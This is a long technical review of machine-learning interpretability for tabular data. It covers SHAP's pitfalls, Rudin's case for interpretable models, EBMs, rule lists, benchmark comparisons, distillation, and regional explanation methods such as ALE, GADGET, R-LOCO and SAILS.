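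*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), a Microsoft Research project, concluded that data scientists tend to over-trust two interpretability tools, SHAP and a package for additive models, which people can read directly. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, observed 11 as they used the tools to look for such problems, and then surveyed 197. The survey is an important part of the evidence because 11 people are too few to show how common a mistake is.

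*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes how this can affect decisions. Passi and Jackson, who did fieldwork with a corporate data science team, saw project managers declare a model "useful" based entirely on its importance list. When some rankings looked odd, a data scientist reminded the managers that models do not approach data as humans do. That may be true, but someone could use the same reply to excuse a real error.

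In the user study *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants said that SHAP's plots confused them, and one complained of "too many bars and numbers". These eight had still scored higher on one of the study's tasks, so feeling confused did not mean they had learned nothing. The researchers also noticed that SHAP draws long bars even when every feature contributes little, so a reader who doesn't check the scale may mistake small effects for large ones.

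Kaur (2024) notes that some tools let users explore the data and the model interactively, rather than only view fixed plots. Still, Naqvi (2026) says interpretability tools have had "mixed success in practice".

### The case for imperfect tools

Christoph Molnar, who co-wrote the list of pitfalls, still thinks analysts should keep using these methods. In the essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, he criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until researchers have defined exactly what it measures. He argues that an example in which a method misleads does not show that it misleads too often to be useful.

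In Molnar's experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model, and partial dependence curves seldom look very different from alternatives designed for correlated features. He acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, and it conflicts with the strong disagreements that Krishna and colleagues measured between attribution methods. He considers it infeasible to measure the net benefit, because that would require a representative sample of real applications and a way to score their success.

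The simulations by Wang and colleagues partly support him, since SHAP was usually right about simple questions of direction and rank. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of an error. A developer who uses SHAP to search for faulty data can check each suspected fault against the records, so an error wastes little time. A hospital that withdraws treatment because of a score may not discover the mistake until patients die. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

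## Models that can be read directly

Molnar defends imperfect tools on the assumption that the analyst has a model too complicated to read. Rudin (2018) disputes that assumption in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that, for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, developers should train a model that people can read instead of training a *black box* and explaining it afterwards. She uses "black box" to mean a function that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that a company keeps secret.

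### The case for replacing black boxes

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace the model. If a simpler substitute agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, its explanations are wrong for the other 10%, and she sees no reason to trust such a system.

A substitute can also match the original model's predictions while using different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, the proprietary reoffending score, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race because the linear model did. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a substitute can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS may compute without it.

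This argument is about substitute models. A partial dependence curve or permutation score isn't meant to reproduce every prediction, and Rudin would call such results "summary statistics" instead of explanations. Bordt and colleagues hold a similar view.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than black boxes, especially for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Many developers accept black boxes because they expect to lose accuracy otherwise. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

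Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If a clerk has a 1% chance of mistyping each input, and the errors are independent, then $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73%, of the forms contain at least one mistake.

Rudin concedes that readable models take more computing time and expert work, and that companies would find it hard to charge for a rule anyone can copy. She therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

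### Replies to Rudin

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without copying the model's calculation. Human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and people rely on those explanations anyway. In one experiment the paper cites, radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when a heat map showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the system. They also became better at overruling the system when it was wrong.

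However, Hatherley and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made teams perform worse. The X-ray experiment compared a black box with explanations to one without, so it can't show whether a readable model would have done better than either.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that post-hoc explanations help developers debug models and help when all parties share a goal, but are of very limited use when interests conflict, as between a lender and a rejected applicant. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, so a lender could pick the most convenient explanation, and the applicant would have no true explanation to check it against. *Post-Hoc Explanations* also argues that readable models would probably be harder to manipulate, but warns that requiring them may impede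 innovation.

### Additive models

A *generalized additive model* with selected pair terms is the most thoroughly tested alternative to a black box on tabular data. In this form, which follows Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, it is

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\big) = \beta + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)\in \mathcal I} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

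Here $\beta$ is a constant, each $f_j$ is a curve of any shape, and $\mathcal I$ is a short list of interacting pairs. The function $g$ sets the scale on which the terms add up. Prices need no conversion, but for yes-or-no outcomes the scale is usually log-odds.

Suppose a model of house prices, in thousands of dollars, has a constant of 240 and three curves with three steps each:

| Feature | Low | Middle | High |
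|---|---|---|---|
| Area | under 70 m²: −70 | 70 to 120 m²: +10 | over 120 m²: +90 |
| Distance | under 3 km: +40 | 3 to 7 km: −5 | over 7 km: −30 |
| Age | under 10 years: +25 | 10 to 50 years: −10 | over 50 years: +5 |

For a 30-year-old house of 100 square metres, five kilometres from the centre, the model predicts 240 + 10 − 5 − 10 = 235. These four numbers are both the explanation and the whole calculation, with no sampling and no imaginary houses. According to the table, reducing the distance from five kilometres to two would add 45 to the prediction for any house, which would bring this one to 280.

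A pair term adds another table. Suppose the model adds 15 for mid-sized houses within three kilometres and nothing for those at three to seven. The change is then worth 60 to this house, and a reader has to consult two tables to work that out.

The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) builds such a model out of small decision trees:

1. Divide the values of each feature into bins and start from a constant prediction.
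2. Fit a small tree that uses only the first feature to the current errors, and add a small fraction of its output to that feature's curve.
3. Recompute the errors, do the same for the next feature, and cycle through all the features many times.
4. Add up the trees for each feature, which gives one curve per feature.
5. Keep the curves fixed, rank pairs with FAST by how much they would reduce the remaining errors, and fit the best pairs in the same way.
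6. Repeat the procedure on several samples of the data and average the results.

If houses near the centre sell for 20 more than the current prediction and the fraction is 0.01, one step raises the distance curve there by 0.2. Because the steps are small, the order of the features matters little and correlated features tend to share the credit, whereas in ordinary boosting the feature chosen first can get most of it.

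### Sparse trees and scoring systems

Some models are short enough to fit on a card. Rudin gives a *rule list* that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
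- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no criminal record. A defence lawyer can read this rule and see what to challenge, though being readable doesn't make it fair.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising the training error plus a penalty for size:

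$$\min_{f}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)\neq y_i\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{size}(f)$$

The size of a rule list is the number of rules, and the size of a tree can be the number of leaves. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A tree with five leaves and an error of 30% scores 0.35, which is better than the 0.47 scored by a tree with 20 leaves and an error of 27%.

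Ordinary tree algorithms choose one split at a time, so they may use 200 conditions when five would do. Algorithms such as CORELS search for the best model overall, which can take far longer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) found that optimal trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and about as accurate, but took roughly 100 times as long to train.

A scoring system adds up whole-number points. Rudin describes one that predicts arrest within three years of release. It gives one point each for at least two prior arrests, at least five prior arrests, a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and an age of 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for an age of 40 or over. The predicted risk is $1/(1+e^{1-\text{score}})$, so a 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores two points and has a risk of 73.1%. Doctors have written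 hundreds of similar systems by hand, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the features and points in Rudin's example from data.

### Accuracy against boosted trees and foundation models

Recent benchmarks support Rudin's view of the trade-off fairly well when the readable model is an EBM. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. The EBM had the best average rank, 2.75, followed by the boosted-tree libraries LightGBM at 2.80 and XGBoost at 3.20. On the 24 real datasets, LightGBM's average AUC was slightly higher, at 0.9094 to the EBM's 0.9080. The paper's own, more compact models trailed these three by 0.006 to 0.014 on average, so the extra simplicity reduced accuracy somewhat.

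*Tabular foundation models* are harder to match. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, often simulated ones. They take the training rows of a new table as input and make predictions without further training. Jia and colleagues compared six models on small regression datasets. The foundation model TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, compared with about 2.3 for an EBM and 3.30 for XGBoost.

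In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models, including the EBM, on 51 carefully chosen datasets. When they combined several tuned versions of each model, two neural networks and two boosted-tree libraries ranked in the top four. Foundation models led on the smaller datasets. An EBM can therefore often match a boosted-tree model, but it is seldom the most accurate option. The ranks don't show how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing an EBM.

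The results for EBMs don't extend to every readable model. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but didn't include any black-box models. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, clearly beat linear models and single trees. In classification, the EBM had only a slight lead, and most other methods were hard to tell apart by performance.

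Foundation models may also become partly readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of such models so that each prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes. The changed models were about as accurate as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. If the model predicts house prices, for example, a reader can see which earlier sales determined a prediction, but the network that computes the weights is still too large to read.

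### The cardiovascular audit

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of both an EBM and post-hoc explanations. The researchers trained ten models on a 2022 US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had already had a heart attack. Two of the 39 features, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, partly reveal the answer because they tend to follow from heart disease being found, so the researchers also trained the models without them.

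| Model | AUC, all features | AUC without the two |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabPFN | 0.8905 | 0.8395 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Removing the two features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes. But even logistic regression came within 0.0025 of the EBM's AUC, so flexible models gain little on this task. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that an EBM would match the other models on data with complicated interactions.

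The researchers could read an EBM's global importances directly from its terms, so they checked post-hoc tools against them. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by querying a model, reached 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. If there were no ties, it put 86% and 94% of pairs, respectively, in the same order as the EBM.

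LIME stayed near 0.63 however many samples it used. Its ten strongest features had a Jaccard similarity of 0.45 with the true ten. Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe this as getting roughly half of them wrong, but 0.45 corresponds to about six correct features out of ten.

This evidence is unusually direct because both tools were applied to a model whose feature importances were already known. But some of the mismatch may not be estimation error. SHAP divides each pair term between two features, and LIME starts from a local slope, so neither need match the EBM's own importances even with unlimited samples. TreeSHAP reached 0.884, but it was applied to XGBoost, so that figure also reflects differences between XGBoost and the EBM.

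The team also edited the EBM to make it fairer. With one threshold for everyone, the share of past heart attacks it detected was 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Deleting every term that involved sex left a gap of 4.3 points, because other features carry information about sex. Also adding a separate constant for each sex reduced the gap to 1.0 point. XGBoost with separate thresholds had a similar gap of 1.1 points, so the EBM's advantage was that anyone could inspect the edit.

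### What a readable model leaves open

An additive model shows its own calculation exactly, but correlated features can trade effects between their curves. If a table contains two copies of floor area, any function $h$ can move from one curve to the other without changing a prediction:

$$\big[f_1(x)+h(x)\big]+\big[f_2(x)-h(x)\big]=f_1(x)+f_2(x)$$

One curve could then fall with area while the other rises steeply. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) produced a milder case in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. They doubled the recorded bicycle rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18 degrees and trained a neural network on the altered data. An additive summary of the network showed a bump in the temperature curve, but also in the curve for the "feels like" temperature, which has a correlation of 0.988 with the actual temperature.

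Many additive models can be about equally accurate. Tan and colleagues cite research in which different ways of training additive models gave contradictory results. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, describes a large Rashomon set as useful because an analyst can choose a readable model from it. That helps a hospital that needs one good model, but it does not help a biologist find out which of two correlated genes matters. In tests by Gan and colleagues, simple models did not consistently have more stable rankings.

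Larger models are also harder to read. A model with 37 features, as in the heart attack audit, has 37 curves as well as its pair terms. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair surfaces in current models are too irregular to interpret or to check against expert knowledge. Koike instead restricts each surface to a single smooth peak, and on six datasets the accuracy approached that of models with unrestricted pairs. Without such a restriction, an analyst with dozens of curves is likely to fall back on a ranked list of average contributions, which has the same weakness as averaged SHAP values.

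Even small models can be hard to use. In a study of 50 people with technical training, Tan and colleagues showed 24 of them either five additive curves or a tree of depth four. In their descriptions, 42% of the people who saw the curves mentioned rush hour, while nobody who saw the tree did. But only 33% of the curve group and 25% of the tree group could calculate how the prediction changed when the temperature rose from 15 to 20 degrees. Everyone who saw a smaller tree with two features could do it, though that tree was less accurate. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough.

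### Distilling a black box into an additive model

An organisation that can't replace its black box can train a readable *student* to imitate it, a method called *distillation*. For a black box $F$ and an additive student, the training problem is

$$\min_{h_0,\dots,h_p}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(F(x_i)-h_0-\sum_j h_j(x_{ij})\Big)^2$$

The student learns from the black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. Tan and colleagues distilled neural networks on five datasets and measured how well each student predicted the recorded outcomes. The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better) for the first two datasets and the AUC for the other three.

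| Dataset | Neural network | Additive student | Student with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Loans (error) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 |
| Magic, a physics dataset (AUC) | 0.941 | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia (AUC) | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Credit risk (AUC) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 |

The student was as accurate as the network on the pneumonia and credit data, which supports Rudin's view that nobody needs the black box there. On the bicycle data, the additive student lost much of the network's accuracy, and adding pair terms recovered only about 60% of the loss. The additive student's curves therefore leave out a large part of what the network does.

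A student also reproduces its teacher's mistakes. In a simulation with a purely additive function, the neural network had an error of 0.14 and its student 0.12, while an additive model trained directly on the data had an error of 0.02. The student's curves are useful for examining the network, but the directly trained model represents the process that produced the data much more accurately.

Analysts can add up partial dependence curves to build an additive substitute without training. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that this gives the best additive summary if the features are independent, but not in general. In the earlier example of $x_1x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, the summed curves reproduce none of the variation in the predictions, while a fitted additive student could capture 98.9% of it. On the loan data of Tan and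 colleagues, the summed curves had an error of 4.31, and the distilled student had an error of 2.35.

Jia and colleagues use a black box, TabPFN, only to find which features interact, and then train an EBM with those interactions on the recorded outcomes. In a comparison of nine ways to choose interactions for regression, their method had an average rank of 3.52, compared with 4.64 for FAST. A poor choice of interactions can make this EBM less accurate, but its terms are still the complete calculation behind every prediction.

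## Explanations by region and by rule

An organisation that keeps its black-box model can describe it with more than one number per feature. It can draw curves that avoid most impossible rows, draw separate curves for different groups of rows, or identify a small set of features that almost determines the prediction. The extra detail requires more reading time, computing time or data.

### Accumulated local effects

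The partial dependence curve for house prices relied on imaginary houses, such as a two-room house in the centre with 160 square metres. *Accumulated local effects* (ALE), which Apley and Zhu published in 2020, give a similar curve but change each row much less:

1. Divide the feature's range into short intervals.
2. For each row, predict with the feature at the upper end of the row's own interval and again at the lower end, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
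3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.
5. Shift the curve so that its average is zero.

With interval boundaries $z_0, z_1, \dots$ and $n_k$ rows in interval $k$, the curve before the shift is

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(z_m)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\in(z_{k-1},z_k]}\big[f(z_k,x_{i,-j})-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,-j})\big]$$

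With boundaries at 60, 100 and 160 square metres, houses A and B are in the first interval (which includes its lower end) and house C is in the second. Raising the area from 60 to 100 square metres adds 112 to the prediction for house A and 80 for house B, an average of 96. Raising it from 100 to 160 adds 72 for house C.

| Area | Partial dependence | Average over real houses of that size | ALE before the shift |
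|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 170 | 218 | 0 |
| 100 | 250 | 250 | 96 |
| 160 | 370 | 242 | 168 |

ALE compares each house only with itself at another size, so its curve keeps rising, whereas the average over real houses falls at the end. It changes a house's size only within that house's interval, which can be a few square metres wide when there are thousands of rows. ALE also takes little compute, with two predictions per row for each feature.

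Wide intervals in ALE reintroduce impossible rows, while narrow ones contain few rows and give noisy averages. Near-copies of a feature are a problem at any width. In Ewald and colleagues' regression, the ALE curve would rise for $x_1$ and fall for $x_2$, even though the terms $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ almost cancel on real rows.

The curve also combines differences from different houses, so it may not describe any single house. It rises by 168 between 60 and 160 square metres, but the same increase in area would add 280 to the price of house A under the formula.

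### A flat average with two opposite slopes

Suppose a model predicts the prices of flats. Each floor higher adds $10,000 to a flat's predicted price if the building has a lift and subtracts $10,000 if it doesn't. Half of the flats on every floor are in buildings with a lift.

| Floor | With a lift | Without a lift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 220 | 180 | 200 |
| 5 | 240 | 160 | 200 |

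The partial dependence curve for the floor is flat, and so is the ALE curve, because the differences of +20 and −20 cancel in every interval. A reader would conclude that the floor doesn't matter.

An analyst can avoid this mistake by drawing one individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve per row instead of the average of those curves. Here, the ICE curves would form two groups with opposite slopes. However, they don't show which feature separates the groups, and with several interactions the groups become hard to tell apart.

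Herbinger and colleagues automate the search for that feature with an algorithm called GADGET. It first shifts each row's curve to an average of zero, which removes differences in price level that have nothing to do with the floor. It then measures how much the curves in a region $A$ disagree:

$$R_j(A)=\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in A}\big[h_i(x_k)-\bar h_A(x_k)\big]^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the shifted curve of row $i$, $\bar h_A$ is the average curve in the region, and the $x_k$ are grid points. For one flat of each kind, the shifted curves are (−20, 0, 20) and (20, 0, −20), so the disagreement is 1,600. Splitting the flats by lift reduces it to zero.

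The algorithm tries every possible split on every candidate feature, keeps the one that leaves the least variation among the ICE curves within each part, and repeats the search in each part. It groups rows with similar feature effects, rather than similar outcomes as an ordinary decision tree does. It can also use ALE slopes or SHAP values in place of ICE curves.

Herbinger and colleagues tested the idea on 500 simulated rows in which the slope of $x_1$ was 3 or −3, depending on the sign of $x_3$. They trained a neural network on the data. GADGET then split the rows once, at $x_3=-0.003$, which removed 98.6% of the disagreement between the curves for $x_1$.

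For hourly bicycle rentals, splitting the data into working days and other days removed 88% of the disagreement for the two features studied. The working-day curve peaked at rush hour, while the curve for other days was higher around midday. For a model of COMPAS scores, it took four regions, defined by age and prior crimes, to remove 86% of the disagreement. The model's overall curves showed only slightly higher predicted risk for African-American than for white defendants, but the gap was wider among people over 32 with many prior crimes and among younger people with few.

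### What regional curves cost

Regional explanations get long quickly. Five features in four regions make 20 curves. For a spam filter with 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues narrowed the analysis to 12 features and then found five regions, which makes 60 curves. Even with these regions, a third of the disagreement remained.

Capturing a gradual interaction takes many regions. In the house-price formula, the value of an extra square metre falls steadily with distance. If the houses are evenly distributed over the range of distances, splitting that range into two equal regions leaves a quarter of the variance in that value within the regions, and splitting it into four leaves a sixteenth.

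Choosing the features can also take a lot of computation. Herbinger and colleagues' screening procedure repeatedly shuffles the outcome, so that the features no longer predict it, and retrains the model. It keeps a feature only if its curves disagree more in the original model than in nearly all the retrained ones. They retrained the model 200 times for each real dataset. In a simulation where $x_3$ was a near-copy of an interacting feature, GADGET split on $x_3$ without the screening but not with it. The procedure can still report too many interactions when features depend strongly on each other.

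Herbinger and colleagues tested stability by repeating the simulation with opposite slopes on 30 new samples. All versions chose the correct first split as long as the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$ was at most 0.7. At 0.9, with a neural network, the version based on ALE was right every time, the one based on SHAP in 97% of samples, and the one based on partial dependence in 70%. This is good evidence for using ALE with correlated features. But in a second simulation with five true regions, the ALE version typically produced seven to nine, so its explanations were longer than necessary. They leave the effect of choosing among equally accurate models to later work.

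### Importance scores by region

The same approach works for importance scores. Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO, a regional version of leave-one-covariate-out:

1. Train one model on all the features and one model without each feature.
2. For each row, record how much the loss rises when each feature is missing.
3. Cluster the rows by these numbers instead of by their feature values.
4. Average the numbers within each cluster and use them as the importance scores of its members.

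Their switching model here equals $x_1+x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative and $x_3+x_4$ otherwise, with all features uniform between −1 and 1. In the first region, leaving out $x_1$ or $x_2$ increases the squared error by 1/3 on average, and leaving out $x_3$ or $x_4$ doesn't change it. The second region has the opposite pattern. A global score would be 1/6 for all four features, which is wrong for every row.

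They compared methods on this model and two harder ones over 50 runs. The table shows what share of a row's truly relevant features each method ranked at the top, excluding the features that define the regions.

| Method | Sum of two features | Curved effects | Products of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Global LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
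| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

These designs favour a regional method because each model switches between separate formulas, the features are independent and the outcomes contain no noise. With real outcomes, the change in loss on a single data row is partly due to chance, which makes the data rows harder to cluster. The gap between the first two rows of the table shows how much the results depend on finding the right regions.

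R-LOCO can't detect the opposite slopes in the lift example. For a fifth-floor flat, with or without a lift, leaving out the floor raises the squared error by 400 and leaving out the lift raises it by 1,600. Amoukou and Brunel give a similar counterexample and suggest clustering on the signed change in the prediction as well.

Results on real data were less clear. The features that each method ranked highest were replaced with zeros, and the rise in error was measured. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes dataset. On Californian house prices, it did best for the top three features, but another regional method did slightly better when more features were replaced. Replacing values with zeros can create impossible rows, so this test has the same weakness as shuffling.

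On the Californian data, R-LOCO took 34 seconds to prepare and 0.03 seconds to explain the test rows, while SHAP took 21 seconds in total, so R-LOCO saves time only if the analyst explains many rows. Its accuracy on the simplest design stayed between 96% and 98% when Amoukou and Brunel varied the settings of two clustering algorithms, but fell to 90% with a third, tree-based one. They did not test whether new training samples produce the same regions.

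### The shape of an interaction

Regions describe a gradual interaction poorly, so *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) describes its shape instead. It takes the ALE differences for one feature, such as floor area, and divides each by the width of its interval to get a slope. Within an interval, the slopes can differ between rows only because area interacts with other features. *SAILS* therefore fits an additive model in each interval to predict the slope from the other features.

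In the house-price formula, the slope is $3-0.2\times\text{distance}$ at every area, so each interval gives the same line. Comparing the curves across intervals separates three kinds of interaction:

- For $x_1x_2$, the slope is $x_2$, and the curve is the same in every interval.
- For $x_1^2x_4$, the slope is $2x_1x_4$, and the curve keeps its shape but changes in size.
- For $\sin(\pi x_1x_6)$, the shape itself changes from one interval to the next.

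Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on functions of nine features, five of which interacted with $x_1$. They drew 1,000 rows, used 19 intervals and repeated each test 30 times. With independent features and only pairwise interactions, SAILS found the interacting features with very few false positives and classified every interaction correctly. It also did not flag a useless feature that had a correlation of 0.85 with $x_1$. But strong correlation made some shapes impossible to classify, and interactions among three features distorted the curves.

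These tests used the true function instead of a trained model, which makes the task easier. Each interval held about 53 rows, and the additive model fitted to it had roughly as many adjustable coefficients. The near-perfect fit the paper reports is therefore weak evidence that the curves are right, and Heiß and colleagues note that it can't reveal overfitting.

SAILS was also applied to trained models that explained 80% to 82% of the variance in new data. A support vector machine had mostly linear interactions, while boosted trees had irregular, step-like ones. The shape of an interaction can therefore depend on which of several similarly accurate models the analyst trained.

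In a model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, SAILS detected interactions between solar radiation and all six other features, none with a simple shape. Predicted use rose when low radiation coincided with cold, which Heiß and colleagues attribute to lighting and heating, and when high radiation coincided with heat, which they attribute to cooling. They also attribute higher use at low radiation in summer to cooling. Each explanation is plausible, but that is poor evidence that it is correct, because a plausible explanation is available for either direction. The reader also has to interpret up to 19 curves for each pair of features, and the analysis covers only one main feature at a time.

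### Sets of features that nearly fix the output

A shorter kind of explanation names a few features whose values almost determine the model's decision. It relaxes the logical guarantees of abductive explanations, which often need too many features to be readable. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, define the *relevance* of a feature set $K$ as the probability that two random rows with the same values for $K$ get the same output:

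$$\mathrm{rel}(K)=P\big(f(x)=f(z)\mid x_K=z_K\big)$$

Suppose a lender's model approves applicants only if they have a high income and low debt, and each is true of half the applicants, independently. Two applicants with low incomes always get the same decision, while two with high incomes get the same decision half the time, depending on their debts. The relevance of income alone is therefore 0.75, and the relevance of income and debt together is 1. Because most applicants are rejected, even an empty set of features has a relevance of 0.625, so knowing income adds only 0.125.

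The explanation is only a list of features. To turn it into rules, the analyst has to look up the usual decision for every combination of the features' values, which means eight combinations for three yes-or-no features.

The obvious way to find a good set is to add the most helpful feature at each step. This greedy search fails when features help only in combination, like the two coin tosses that predict an outcome only together. Koriche and Bounia instead query the model on many artificial rows and estimate how much of its output depends on each combination of features. If $f$ is coded as −1 or 1 and $f_K$ is its average output given the features in $K$, then

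$$\mathrm{rel}(K)=\tfrac12\big(1+\mathbb{E}[f_K(x)^2]\big)$$

In the lending example, $f_K$ for income is −1 for low incomes and 0 for high ones. Its square averages 0.5, which again gives 0.75. The algorithm drops features with little influence and searches all small subsets of the rest. With a chosen probability, the relevance of its answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

The number of samples grows in proportion to $c^{2k}/\varepsilon^4$, where $k$ is the size limit and $c$ is the largest number of values a feature can take. With yes-or-no features, raising $k$ by one multiplies the number of samples by four. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 16. Koriche and Bounia used $\varepsilon=0.35$ and a hundredth of the samples that their proof requires. Relevance lies between 0.5 and 1, so a margin of 0.35 guarantees little, and the case for the method depends on its measured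 performance.

On simulated functions with hidden combinations of features, the new algorithm found the best set in all 130 runs of one test, while greedy search rarely did. On nine real datasets with 8 to 20 yes-or-no features, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for greedy search. But greedy search always came within 0.018 of the best relevance and took less than a second. On the datasets with reported times, the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features. With about 60 features, it takes several hours and no feature passes the influence threshold. Greedy search is good enough for many real datasets, unless the analyst suspects that features matter only in combination.

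The new algorithm returned the same set in all six runs for every dataset and size limit, while greedy search did so in 24 of 45 cases. The network was apparently the same in each run, so these results show that the algorithm is stable under random sampling but don't test whether it is stable under retraining.

The method also assumes that features are independent. For a model trained on the COMPAS data, the best three features were being over 31, being under 25 and having more than two prior offences, so the calculation included people who were both over 31 and under 25.

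### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

The proposals so far produce different kinds of output, which makes them hard to compare. Selbæk and Hammer suggest comparing explanations that assign an effect to each feature value by how well they predict the model's output. They shift each feature's curve so that it averages zero, add the curves to the average prediction, and measure the $R^2$ between these sums and the model's predictions on held-out rows. For SHAP, which gives separate values for each row, they first average the values within 20 bins of each feature.

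The partial dependence curves for the three houses add up to 229, 223 and 258, while the model's predictions are 218, 250 and 242. The $R^2$ is −0.95, which is worse than predicting the average for every house. SHAP values would score 1 on these houses because they add up to each prediction by design. The test is informative only on rows that were not used to build the explanation.

Selbæk and Hammer applied it to four families of models on 13 real datasets and nine simulated designs. Partial dependence did slightly better than SHAP when the features were independent, but SHAP did better on real data with dependent features. As a control, they smoothed the model's own predictions in the same way, without using an explanation method. This control did worse than every explanation method, so the smoothing alone can't account for the scores.

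They also damaged explanations by known amounts to test whether existing quality measures would detect the damage. A measure called infidelity did not give a shuffled explanation a worse score, and measures that favour simplicity gave the damaged explanations better scores than the intact ones. These results are a strong reason not to choose an explanation method by such scores alone.

A good score on the new test still doesn't show that each feature has the right curve, because effects can shift between the curves of duplicate features without changing the sum, as in an additive model. This may partly explain SHAP's lead on dependent data, because averaging SHAP values within bins lets one feature's curve carry information about others. The test covers only sums of single-feature curves, so any interaction the curves leave out worsens the score. The test requires no extra model training,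 but Selbæk and Hammer did not check how much the scores depend on the number of bins.
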